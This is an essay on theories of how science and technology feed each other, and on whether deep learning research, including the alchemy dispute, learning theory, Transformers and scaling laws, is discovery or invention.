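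### The chain-linked model

In *An Overview of Innovation*, Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg propose the chain-linked model as an alternative to the linear model. In their model, which has five paths, science runs alongside the work of innovation and engineers use science whenever they need it.

The central path starts with a possible market and a first design, and continues through detailed design, testing and production to sales. The second carries information from each step back to earlier ones, as when customers' complaints lead to a new design. The third connects every step to existing knowledge and, if that is not enough, to new research. The fourth connects research directly with invention, for the less common cases in which new science starts an innovation, as with semiconductors and lasers. The fifth leads from industry back to science, because companies supply instruments and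 support research in the sciences behind their products.

The order of steps on the third path affects costs. Kline and Rosenberg imagine an engineer who wants a car engine to use less fuel, which requires mixing fuel and air much more thoroughly than usual. The engineer first tries to think of a device that would do this, then asks colleagues, reads the literature and consults experts. Research is slower and more expensive, so it is worth paying for only if all these steps fail. On their account, most innovation uses what people in the company already know.

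Engineers' problems can also lead to new science and mathematics. Thomas Edison often expressed contempt for mathematicians, but to plan his lighting system he had to pay one to analyse the parallel circuit, in which each lamp has its own connection to the supply. While studying the flow of air over wings, Ludwig Prandtl devised a method of calculation that grew into a branch of mathematics.

However, some of the most useful discoveries might never have happened if research began only when designers got stuck. Works in Progress quotes the economist Richard Nelson, who doubted that scientists looking for a way to examine internal organs around 1900 would have discovered X-rays. The fourth path leaves room for such discoveries but does not explain where they come from. Almost any history fits the model, since influence can run along any of the five paths. The model also includes no quantities,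 so it cannot estimate how much faster invention would go with twice as much research. It is therefore more useful as a list of connections to check than as a basis for forecasts.

### Stokes's quadrants

In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), Donald Stokes looked at researchers' motives rather than at whether discovery or invention comes first. He replaced the single scale from basic to applied research with two questions: whether the research aims at fundamental understanding, and whether it aims at a use. The answers give four combinations.

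| | No use in view | Use in view |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Niels Bohr's model of the atom | Louis Pasteur's work on microbes |
| **Does not seek it** | Surveys of particular things, such as the markings of birds | Edison's work on the light bulb |

Pasteur is the important case because his research aimed at both understanding and practical use. He discovered the role of microbes in fermentation while helping makers of wine, beer and vinegar with practical problems. Stokes concluded that governments do not have to choose between useful and fundamental research, since some projects are both, though Pasteur's example does not show how common such projects are.

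A LessWrong essay, also called *Pasteur's quadrant*, shortens the two aims to "discovery" and "invention". These names are convenient but can mislead, because Stokes classified research by what inspires it, not by what it produces. Jansky, for example, was looking for the source of telephone static when he discovered radio waves from the Milky Way. Edison's name is also an awkward label for research without theory. He tested thousands of materials for the filament of his bulb, but he knew from the physics of circuits that he wanted one with high resistance. A high-resistance lamp that runs on 100 volts and 1 ampere uses the same power as a low-resistance lamp that runs on 10 volts and 10 amperes, but wastes only a hundredth as much energy in the same supply wires.

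In a second diagram, which few people cite, Stokes showed understanding and technology each advancing partly on its own and partly through research like Pasteur's. Many readers have taken him to mean that all research should be like Pasteur's, and *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* (Klahr, 2019) shows that he did not. Other writers often add arrows pointing towards Pasteur to the table, but Stokes drew none. The misreading has practical consequences. Klahr, a psychologist, quotes two management scholars who wrote that researchers interested only in knowledge, or only in use, probably did not belong in a professional school. He also gives his own example of a path from use to understanding, in which problems with electric power networks eventually led to abstract mathematical theories of networks.

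### Two equations for science and technology

Venkatesh Narayanamurti, a physicist and former Bell Labs researcher, developed a more symmetrical account with two co-authors. He and Tolu Odumosu argued in *Cycles of Invention and Discovery* (2016) that neither science nor engineering regularly leads. With Jeff Tsao, who had already tried to generalise Stokes's scheme in *Galileo's stream* (2008), he then wrote *The Genesis of Technoscientific Revolutions* (2021). They treat science and technology as two stocks of knowledge, *S* and *T*. New science and new technology, here written *S*′ and *T*′, each depend on both stocks:

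*S*′ = *f*(*S*, *T*)

*T*′ = *g*(*S*, *T*).

For Carnot, *T* included the steam engine, and for Shockley, *S* included quantum mechanics. The equations express this two-way influence without specifying *f* or *g*, so they would hold even if technology had only a tiny effect on science. The historical cases can therefore support the equations without showing how strong the feedback is.

Histories can easily give too much credit to a famous theory. The discovery that made an atomic bomb look possible was nuclear fission, in 1938, together with evidence that each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that can split others. Narayanamurti, in one of his examples, says instead that the discovery that mass and energy are equivalent catalysed the bomb's invention. But that equivalence applies to burning coal as well, so it could not by itself have shown that a bomb was possible.

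Narayanamurti and Tsao also define research and development unusually, with research as work that overturns what experts expected and development as work that confirms and extends it. Their paper *The co-evolution of technoscientific knowledge* compares research to Kuhn's revolutionary science and the economist Brian Arthur's radical engineering, and development to normal science and standard engineering. Research and development can therefore each produce either discoveries or inventions. For example, scientists who measure a known constant to one more decimal place are doing development, while the work that produced the point-contact transistor was research, even though the result was a device.

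This definition is hard to apply in advance, because nobody can be sure that a project will surprise people. Narayanamurti accepts this and concludes that sponsors should fund people rather than projects, and should not expect research to yield benefits on a schedule. That advice does not follow from the definition alone, because a sponsor could instead fund many small projects and expand the ones that produce surprises.

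The last distinction is between finding answers and finding questions. Shockley's group had a known question, how to replace the vacuum tube, and looked for an answer. Carnot's achievement was partly to ask how efficient any engine could be, while others compared particular engines. An answer can also come before its question. Tsao and Narayanamurti borrow the word "exaptation" from biology for the reuse of an old solution on a new problem. For example, Java's inventors designed it for consumer electronics, but it succeeded on the World Wide Web. Exaptation helps explain why a large stock of technology may be valuable even to people who do not know what they will need.

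### Why techniques stop improving

None of these models explains why feedback between science and technology was so weak for most of history and then became strong. In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, Mokyr (2001) looks for the answer in each technique's epistemic base, the knowledge of nature behind it, which can be wide or narrow. Techniques with the narrowest base, where people know only that the technique works, are what Mokyr calls "singletons". Inventors usually find them by accident, and although some are very valuable, attempts to improve or adapt them soon bring diminishing returns.

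The eighteenth-century naval surgeon James Lind found that citrus fruit cured scurvy, a disease that killed many sailors. Nuvolari reports this as Mokyr's example of a narrow base, because nobody knew that scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. People therefore could not tell which changes to the cure were safe. Lind recommended preserving the juice by heating it, which destroys much of the vitamin. In the nineteenth century the British navy switched from lemons to West Indian limes, which contain less vitamin C, and scurvy returned on some voyages.

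Steelmaking shows what a wider base of knowledge can do. Pig iron is brittle because it contains too much carbon. One insight that improved steel, according to the Nobel Prize background paper, was that oxygen removes carbon from the molten metal. In 1856 Henry Bessemer announced a process that removed carbon by blowing air through the iron. Other manufacturers bought licences, but their steel cracked. Chemists traced the fault to phosphorus, which Bessemer's own iron lacked. In the late 1870s Sidney Gilchrist Thomas used this knowledge to design a furnace lining that helped remove phosphorus, which let steelmakers use ores that had been almost worthless to them.

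The Nobel background paper applies the same idea to whole economies. Income per person in Britain and Sweden hardly grew between the early fourteenth and early eighteenth centuries, even though people adopted windmills, heavy ploughs and the printing press. Since the early nineteenth century, it has grown by nearly 2 per cent a year in many industrial countries. According to the paper, inventors in the earlier period knew that an invention worked but rarely knew why, so they wasted effort on projects such as perpetual motion machines, and improvements did not build on each other.

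The timing fits Mokyr's explanation but also fits others, since much else changed in the same centuries. Nuvolari reviews the main disagreements. In 1974, the historian Rupert Hall defended the older view that science contributed very little to the early Industrial Revolution. Mokyr largely accepts this for specific scientific theories, but argues that inventors drew on a much larger body of useful knowledge, including craft experience and measurement, which spread as books, learned societies and workshops made it easier to obtain.

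Robert Allen, another economic historian, attributes Britain's lead to prices. Wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour and burned fuel paid for themselves in Britain before they did elsewhere. Mokyr and two colleagues answered that industry often started in English counties where wages were low but skilled mechanics were plentiful. Nuvolari thinks the two explanations may be complementary. This seems right, because Allen's argument is mainly about why people adopted machines and Mokyr's is about why they could keep improving them. A manufacturer with expensive workers has a reason to want a better machine but still needs someone who knows how to build it.

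Gregory Clark objected that Mokyr's history is too loose to test. Nuvolari defends it as a source of hypotheses that others have since tested. For example, Dowey counted libraries, learned societies and similar institutions in English counties and found them an important predictor of inventive activity. This supports Mokyr's claim that access to knowledge mattered, though inventive places may also have founded more libraries.

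Clark's worry is more serious for the epistemic base itself. The Nobel organisation's short profile, *Joel Mokyr* (2025), states that a self-generating series of innovations needs scientific explanations. Mokyr's own definition of the base is much broader and includes rules of engineering practice and even old wives' tales. The broader the definition, the easier it is to say that any technique that kept improving must have had a wide enough base. Testing the claim properly would require measuring what people understood about a set of techniques at one date, then seeing which improved afterwards.

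There are also apparent counterexamples. In the 1750s the engineer John Smeaton built and tested model waterwheels, and found that water falling onto the top of a wheel did about twice as much work as the same water striking it from below. Nuvolari notes that Smeaton cared more about which design worked best than about why. Kline and Rosenberg's bicycle also went through a long series of improvements while its stability remained unexplained. Systematic testing can evidently replace explanation for some techniques, but we still need to explain why it works so much better for bicycles than it did for vaccines.

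### When inventors need a map

Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, treat invention as a search among combinations of components. They suggest that science can direct inventors towards useful combinations, help them rule out hopeless ones, and give them a reason to continue after early failures. They argue that this guidance helps most when components interact strongly, so that changing one alters how well the others work.

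A theory can save an inventor more tests when the components of a device affect each other. Suppose a device has ten components, each with two versions. If the components do not affect each other, an inventor can test one design and then swap the components one at a time, which takes 11 tests. If every component affects every other, the inventor may have to test all 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. A theory that rules out nine combinations in ten would save more than 900 tests in the second case, but at most a few in the first.

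Fleming and Sorenson found support for their argument in patent data. They estimated how strongly components interact from how readily earlier inventors had combined them with others. They treated references to scientific publications as a sign that an inventor had drawn on science. Inventors gained most from science when they worked with strongly interacting components. Both measures are indirect, and patents have the same weaknesses as evidence that citations do. Companies that read scientific papers may also differ from others in ways that improve their inventions.

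The result would still help to reconcile Mokyr's argument with the development of the bicycle. A mechanic can fit better tyres, brakes or bearings without redesigning the rest of the bicycle, and can feel the difference on the next ride. Someone trying to make a vaccine before germ theory had no separate parts to change and no way to see what had gone wrong. If this is correct, a narrow epistemic base does the most harm where parts interact strongly and tests are slow. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* advises companies whose projects keep failing either to use more standardised, separable parts or to invest in basic research that shows where the difficulties lie.

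### A toy model of the feedback

A simple version of Narayanamurti and Tsao's equations shows why the strength of the feedback matters for growth. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Let

*S*′ = *aS* + *bT*

*T*′ = *cS*,

where *S*′ and *T*′ are the amounts added to science and technology each year. The number *a* measures how much existing science helps scientists, *b* how much technology helps them, and *c* how much science helps inventors.

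In the long run both stocks grow at the same rate, *g*. Then *T*′ = *gT*, so *T* = *cS*/*g*. Putting this into the first equation gives *g* = *a* + *bc*/*g*, and therefore

*g* = (*a* + √(*a*² + 4*bc*))/2.

| *a* | *b* | *c* | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | Any positive value | 2% |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3% |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | About 3.6% |

When *b* is zero, science helps inventors but technology doesn't help scientists, as in the simplest linear model. Doubling *c* then eventually doubles the ratio of technology to science, but long-run growth stays at 2 per cent. With feedback, the same doubling raises growth permanently, because the extra technology helps scientists, whose discoveries help inventors again. Long-run growth depends on *b* and *c* only through their product, so better instruments for scientists would raise it as much as an equal proportional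 improvement in turning science into inventions.

A sudden burst of inventions is poor evidence of lasting acceleration. Suppose that both stocks are growing at 3 per cent when *c* doubles. Growth in technology jumps to 6 per cent at once, is still about 4.8 per cent after ten years, and then falls slowly towards 3.6. Growth in science rises more gradually, from 3 per cent to about 3.2 after ten years. Without feedback, growth in technology also jumps, from 2 per cent to 4, but later falls back to 2. A forecaster would therefore learn more by checking whether discoveries have started to come faster too.

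The model leaves out two things that could change these results. New technology depends only on science, although Narayanamurti and Tsao also allow it to depend on existing technology. Adding 0.01*T* to the second equation raises growth in the middle row from 3 to about 3.3 per cent. The model also leaves out the possibility that discoveries and inventions get harder to make. If they do, growth could slow even with strong feedback, and a higher *c* might bring only a temporary gain.

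## Is AI research a science or an engineering practice?

Nearly all recent AI models are neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple calculations. Researchers call training these networks deep learning. They wrote the программs, so they know every step of the arithmetic, but they often cannot explain why one design works better than another. In Mokyr's terms, the field's epistemic base looks narrow. Since 2017 AI researchers have argued in public over whether this is a fault in their field or a normal stage in its history.

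### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received a prize at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper they had published ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he meant researchers used more and more tricks that worked well but that they understood very poorly. One example was batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers during training. Rahimi and Recht wrote in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they did not understand it, but that it "works amazingly well in practice".

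Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the comparison to alchemy insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that inventing new methods is a goal in its own right, and that in the history of technology, devices have "almost always preceded" the theory. Theorists prefer simple phenomena, he wrote, and avoid complex ones until they matter in practice. As a warning, he recalled that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked, because nobody could prove that training would reach a good solution. He compared those researchers to a person who looks for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

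In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and speed everyone up. But he complained that experts talked about entire models instead of small building blocks, so newcomers could not learn what the experts knew. He wanted simple experiments and theorems that people could teach to each other, not more mathematics for its own sake. The addendum likewise asks for "more effort in justification, not less invention", and for controlled experiments like those in physics, instead of "trying things until they work".

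The addendum also gives a small example of what such work can achieve. In the speech, Rahimi had presented one network's failure to train after a change in how the software rounded numbers as a sign that the training method was fragile. A colleague then found that the software had rounded one setting from 0.999 to 1, which made the program divide by zero. Rahimi and Recht accepted that this was an ordinary bug and therefore weak evidence about the method. They kept two other cases, in which changing only the order of additions had led training to a very different solution.

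According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues later proposed some remedies: removing the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and running basic sanity tests on its results. If a team changes the data, the network's layers and the training schedule at once and the score rises by three points, removing each change in turn is the simplest way to find out which ones mattered.

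### How well LeCun's examples hold up

LeCun gave five examples of inventions that came before their theory. In each case, people already knew something relevant.

| Invention | Theory that LeCun says came later | What people already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope | Optics | A geometry of light and vision that went back to antiquity |
| Steam engine | Thermodynamics | Air exerts pressure |
| Aeroplane | Aerodynamics | Cayley's principle, and measurements of lift and drag |
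| Radio and data communication | Information theory | Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism |
| Computer | Computer science | Turing's 1936 account of a universal computing machine |

Radio is the weakest example. Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948 sets limits on how much information a noisy channel can carry, and engineers had indeed built radios decades earlier without it. But radio depended on a different theory, Maxwell's, and Heinrich Hertz first produced radio waves in the 1880s while testing that theory. The computer is a mixed case. Universities set up computer science departments only after engineers had built computers, but Alan Turing had already proved important results about what such machines could and could not do. (Historians disagree about how much the first builders used them.)

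The history of the aeroplane supports Rahimi's position at least as well as LeCun's. In 1901 the Wright brothers' glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published figures. They built a small wind tunnel, compared well over a hundred model wings, and used the results to design the aircraft that flew in 1903. They had no adequate theory of lift, but they had run the kind of simple, controlled experiments Rahimi asked for.

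LeCun was therefore right that a device can come decades before the theory that best explains it. Five chosen examples cannot show that this happens "almost always", and the transistor is an exception. His point about neural networks is more persuasive, because insisting on proofs did real harm there. The extent of that harm is uncertain, since researchers in the 1990s also lacked the data and compute that later made large networks successful.

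Building something first and explaining it later also suits some technologies better than others. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, written by a cryptography teacher, compares cryptography before Shannon, and before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman's work in the 1970s, to alchemy. Anyone can see whether an aeroplane flies, but a cipher that nobody has broken may still be weak, so its makers need a theory of what an attacker could do. AI developers who want a model to translate well can check the results, much as the Wrights could. When they want to know that no user can trick the model into helping with a weapon, their problem is closer to the cipher maker's.

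### Why deep learning puts performance first

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, returned to the alchemy charge in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He divides rigor into three kinds. Conceptual rigor means using clear terms. Geoffrey Hinton says that large language models understand language, while LeCun says that AI systems are less smart than a cat. Nguyen thinks such disputes persist partly because people use one word for several different abilities. Epistemic rigor means establishing scientific knowledge, which requires predictions, explanations and results that others can reproduce. Operational rigor means making systems perform reliably, through benchmarks, testing, monitoring and safety procedures.

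An aircraft maker's operational rigor rests largely on epistemic rigor, because engineers test an aircraft against a theory of how it should behave. Nguyen argues that in deep learning, operational rigor "substitutes for" understanding. Developers cannot deduce from a theory how a model will behave, so they test the model on a large sample of tasks and adjust it until its scores are good enough.

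He traces this to two features of the field. Developers can use the same score to judge a model and to improve it, and can repeat the process quickly, which doctors cannot do with patients for practical and ethical reasons. AI researchers also make the things they study, and these change much faster than an astronomer's planets. Each new generation of models brings new abilities and failures to explain, so explanations tend to lag behind.

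A field can be a science even if it makes the things it studies. Chemists study compounds they have made, and claims about those compounds are still true or false. The speed of change in AI is a more serious obstacle, because a careful explanation of one model may be out of date by the time it is published.

Nguyen also attributes the present balance to the field's history. Symbolic AI researchers in earlier decades wrote explicit rules and could trace every step a program took, but their programs failed outside narrow settings. Researchers in classical statistical learning used simpler models and could prove theorems about them, but making those models bigger did not reliably improve them. Deep learning researchers gave up much of that understanding, and their networks kept improving with more data and compute.

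Benchmarks can replace understanding only if their scores predict performance outside the test. Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognised cows much more easily on grass than on a beach, because they had partly learned to recognise the grass. A benchmark made of ordinary farm photographs would not have revealed this.

### Exploratory and confirmatory research

In confirmatory research, a scientist predicts a result and then runs an experiment that could prove the prediction wrong. In exploratory research, people start from a system that works, make changes, and keep the ones that help. Nguyen takes this distinction from earlier writers and finds that exploratory research dominates in deep learning.

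A result found by exploration needs a separate test. Suppose, for example, that a team knows its model's mean score accurately and tries 20 changes, none of which has any real effect. It trains each version once, and chance makes the scores vary with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. On average, the best of the 20 will beat the old mean by about 0.9 points. If the team reports only that version, it will appear to have improved the model. If it instead predicts that the version will do better again and retrains it several times from different random starting points, the gain will probably disappear.

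Nguyen reports that implementations of the same algorithm can perform very differently, and that comparisons between algorithms depend heavily on their settings. A team may therefore reproduce a published score exactly and still find that the reported advantage of method A over method B disappears with other data or settings.

Still, exploratory research is not the same as engineering. Scientists explore too, as Galvani was doing when he noticed the frog's leg twitch, and engineering can include something close to confirmation, as when wind tunnel staff retested Davis's wing for an aircraft company. Deep learning researchers explore a lot but confirm too little, which is a weakness in both science and engineering.

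### How an earlier theory failed

Before 2016 many theorists hoped to explain deep learning by proving limits on how badly a trained network could do on new examples. The limits had roughly this form:

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + complexity,

where "complexity" measures how many different patterns networks of that kind could fit. If the complexity term was small, good performance in training guaranteed good performance later.

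*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, describes the experiment that did most to end this hope. In 2016 Zhang, Recht and colleagues took standard sets of labelled pictures and replaced the labels with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". Ordinary networks, trained in the usual way, memorised the random labels. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one network gave the assigned random label for 95.2 per cent of its training pictures.

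The result makes any limit useless if its complexity term ignores the data. If a network is trained on pictures in ten categories with random labels, it can make no errors on the training pictures, but it will be wrong about 90 per cent of the time on new ones, since it can only guess. For the inequality to hold, the complexity term must be at least about 90 percentage points. The same term applies when the network is trained on the correct labels, so the theory guarantees only that its error will be no more than about 90 per cent, though its actual error is far lower. The experiment was easy to understand and repeat, and it showed theorists that they needed to consider the data and the course of training as well as the network.

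### The case for a new theory

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), fourteen researchers argue that a better theory is emerging. They call it learning mechanics because it would describe how a network changes during training, much as mechanics describes how bodies move. It would predict averages and totals, not the value of each parameter.

They offer five kinds of evidence. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Large networks become easier to analyse if they are treated as infinitely large, just as the gas laws assume an enormous number of molecules. Some overall quantities follow simple rules, including the scaling laws that link a model's error to its size, data and compute. Theorists can work out how to choose some training settings. And networks with different designs often develop similar internal representations,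 which suggests a common cause.

The simplest solvable case has two layers with one parameter each, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and multiplies its input by both. Let *a* = *w*₁*w*₂ be the network's overall multiplier and *s* the correct one, which is larger when the input and output are more strongly related in the data. Training changes each parameter at a rate equal to the other parameter times the remaining error, *s* − *a*. If both parameters start out equal, *a* therefore grows at the rate

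*a*′ = 2*a*(*s* − *a*).

Growth is slow at first because *a* is tiny, then speeds up, and stops when *a* reaches *s*. Starting from *a*₀, the network is halfway there at time

*t* = ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1)/(2*s*).

With *a*₀ = 0.001, the two-layer network is halfway to learning a strong relationship of *s* = 4 after about 1.0 units of time, and a weak one of *s* = 1 after about 3.5. A single-layer network follows *a*′ = *s* − *a* instead, and is halfway after about 0.7 units in both cases. The second layer therefore makes the network learn strong relationships first.

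In 2014 Saxe and colleagues showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, larger networks of this type can be described by many separate equations like this one, so they learn stronger patterns in the data before weaker ones. Simon and colleagues note that realistic networks also often learn simple functions before complex ones. The solved case may explain why, though it leaves out the non-linear steps that real networks need for most tasks.

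### What engineers have gained from it

The clearest practical result comes from imagining a network of infinite width, where width is the number of units in each layer. A network adds up the contributions of its units, so theorists have to divide the sum by something to stop it from growing without limit. If they divide by the square root of the width, which is 100 for a network with 10,000 units, each unit has to change its contribution by only 0.01 to change the output by 1. As the width increases, the units hardly change, and theorists call this "lazy" training. If they divide by the full width instead, each unit has to change its contribution by 1, so it can learn to respond to new features of the data.

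Theorists studied lazy networks first because the mathematics is easier. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, warns that a theorem about lazy networks may explain why training succeeds without explaining how networks learn features.

Greg Yang and colleagues used the other kind of limit to work out how training settings should change with width. Their scheme is called the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Normally the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so a value that suits a small model is too high for a large one. With μP the best rate stays nearly constant, so a team can find it on a small model and use it on the large one. If the small model takes 1 per cent as much compute to train, testing 20 learning rates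 on it takes a fifth of the compute of one large training run, instead of 20 large runs.

Simon and colleagues also list new optimisers (the algorithms that adjust parameters) and methods for tracing a model's output back to its training data. They admit that nobody can reliably calculate from first principles how steep a scaling law will be, and that the theory behind μP does not fully explain why it works at the widths people use. Nearly nine years after Rahimi's speech, they write that training and using large models "remains more alchemy than science".

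A LessWrong post, *Quick paper review* (2026), calls the applications of deep learning theory weak. Its author thinks theorists have mostly explained facts that were already known, and heard from engineers that academic theory had not helped them with large language models. The post treats μP as an exception, but adds that people could have found similar rules by experiment or with very simple models. A few days later, the same author partly softened this view in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, after finding some of the work on infinite networks more interesting than expected.

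The theory behind μP can be useful even if people could have found μP by trial and error. Miller said that nuclear power could also have been found that way, but conceded that it would have taken much longer. The reviewer's other point is harder to answer, because one widely cited success in hyperparameter tuning (choosing such settings) is little to show for a decade of theory. Present evidence gives much more support to a theory of parts of the training process than to one that engineers could use to decide what to build.

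### Do the valuable capabilities resist explanation?

A more radical view is that no theory could explain what people most want from AI. Cheng (2026) argues for this in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* by comparing large language models (LLMs) with expert systems. Programmers in the 1980s built expert systems by interviewing specialists and turning their knowledge into "if this, then that" rules.

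Cheng argues by contradiction. If people could fully explain an LLM, they would have a set of readable rules that described what it does with every input, which would amount to an expert system. But expert systems are weaker than LLMs, so the rules cannot exist, and whatever makes LLMs better must lie in the part that no rules capture.

The history is sound, but it shows only that the expert systems people wrote, which contained what specialists could put into words in interviews, were weaker. Other sets of rules might not be, including sets that researchers might extract from a trained network. In one sense a complete set already exists, since an LLM is a long list of exact arithmetical instructions. Cheng would answer that no person could grasp billions of them. That is true, but then the argument shows only that no short list of rules reproduces everything an LLM does.

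Scientists seldom demand that much of an explanation. Physicists can explain why a gas presses on its container without following each molecule. Similarly, the equation for the two-layer network explains the order in which the network learns without predicting its answer to every question. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are valuable, especially for safety, so Cheng's argument doesn't apply to most of what theorists hope to achieve.

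Cheng also offers a deeper reason, drawing on Polanyi's idea that people know more than they can tell. In the Chinese story of Cook Ding, a master butcher adjusts the angle of his wrist, the force and the depth of the cut together, and each depends on the others. Cheng concludes that language cannot capture such continuous dependence even in principle, because it is made of separate symbols. Yet physicists routinely write down continuous dependence in differential equations. In the two-layer network, each parameter's rate of change depends on the other parameter, and one line of symbols describes both. A skill like Cook Ding's may be far too complex for anyone to write down, but that limit comes from the size of the task and the effort it takes, and better tools can raise it.

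The inference from "not fully explained" to "valuable" is weaker still. Researchers understand some useful things that networks do, and nobody fully understands why models invent false references, a behaviour with no value. The argument holds only as a historical claim. People turned to machine learning largely because they had failed to write down rules for tasks such as recognising a face, so many of the capabilities that made LLMs valuable were bound to be unexplained at first. This suggests that invention will run ahead of explanation for some time, but not that the gap is permanent.

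### Which parts are discovery and which are invention

Batch normalisation is a clear case of invention. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015, and other researchers adopted it because networks trained faster with it. Ioffe and Szegedy suggested that it worked by keeping each layer's inputs from shifting during training. Later experiments cast doubt on that explanation, but the method was still useful. New network designs, optimisers and training recipes are mostly inventions too.

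Simon and colleagues describe a regularity that Cohen and colleagues found in 2021, which is a good example of discovery because it would be true even if no engineer ever used it. Training moves a network's parameters downhill on a surface whose height is the error. If the surface is a simple valley with curvature *λ*, and the learning rate is *η*, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − *ηλ*. When *λ* is greater than 2/*η*, each step overshoots by more than the last and training should break down. With a learning rate of 0.01, that limit is a curvature of 200. Cohen and colleagues measured the curvature for several kinds of network and found that it rose to about 2/*η* and then stayed there, while the error kept falling. Theorists later worked out that the overshooting pushes the network towards flatter parts of the surface.

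Discoveries about AI can also be true but of little use. *Position: Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that there is little evidence that some famous puzzles, such as grokking, occur in real applications. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. This is an objection to research priorities, and researchers who study grokking could reply that Volta's contemporaries also had no application for the twitching of a frog's leg.

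Many projects produce both a discovery and an invention. μP is a recipe that engineers judge by the compute it saves, but it came from a finding about which infinitely wide networks can learn features. An ordinary paper that introduces a new method usually also claims a discovery, that the method beats an older one. The field's standards are weakest for such claims, since a team can easily mistake the luckiest of 20 attempts for an improvement.

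Most deep learning research is therefore engineering by its usual measure of success, though a smaller science of how networks learn is developing alongside it. Nguyen thinks that understanding matters more than performance for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A company can use a benchmark to show that its model writes good programs. But to know that the model will not pursue some other goal in an untested situation, its researchers need to find out what the model has learned and why, which they cannot learn from a high score.

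## Are new AI capabilities invented or discovered?

Developers invent the methods that produce AI models, but they mostly have to discover what the finished models can do. Since 2017, they have made such discoveries through a new network design, measurements of how models improve with size, new prompting methods, and a new way of training models to reason.

### The Transformer

In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's large language models. They were trying to improve machine translation. At the time, most translation networks read a sentence one word at a time and updated a running summary, so a computer could not work on all the words at once during training. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues had added a mechanism called attention, which let a network also draw directly on individual words of the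 original sentence. The Google team kept attention and dropped the word-by-word reading.

Attention is a kind of weighted average. For each word the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update one word, it compares that word's query with every word's key, which gives a score *s* for each. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1,

weight of word *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (sum of exp(*s*) over all the words),

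and uses the weighted average of the values to update the word. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The transformer's design was an invention, and its parts had purposes. The team divided every attention score by a fixed number because they suspected that very large scores would slow down learning. They still had to run experiments to find out how well the network translated. It beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than 2 points on the usual scale, and using one set of attention weights in each layer instead of eight lowered the result by about 0.9 points.

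*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with small networks in which the Transformer's advantage over an older word-by-word design grows with compute. This was the fact about the Transformer that later mattered most, but it took longer to find because the inventors could not have learned it from translation scores at one or two sizes.

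### Scaling laws, and an estimate that went wrong

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly each one predicted the next token, a word or part of a word. With enough data and training, the error *L* depended on the number of parameters *N* in a regular way:

*L* = (*N*₀/*N*)^0.076,

where *N*₀ is a constant. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore has about 84 per cent of the error. Nobody chose the exponent, so this was a discovery. It is a fact about manufactured things, like Smeaton's finding about waterwheels, and it could be different for another network design or another kind of text.

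Kaplan's team also estimated how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a budget *C* is about 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. They concluded that the best model size grows as *C*^0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

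In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. To test this they built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher used about the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. On a broad test of school and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent and Gopher 60 per cent.

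Gundlach and colleagues report that later researchers found the 2020 estimate was wrong because Kaplan's team had used small models and left out the embedding parameters, which make up the table that converts each token into numbers. In a small model, this table can hold most of the parameters. For example, a model with 4 layers, a width of 256 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 3 million parameters outside the table and 13 million in it. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 470 times as many parameters outside the table, but only about 97 times as many in total. Counting only the parameters outside the table therefore makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

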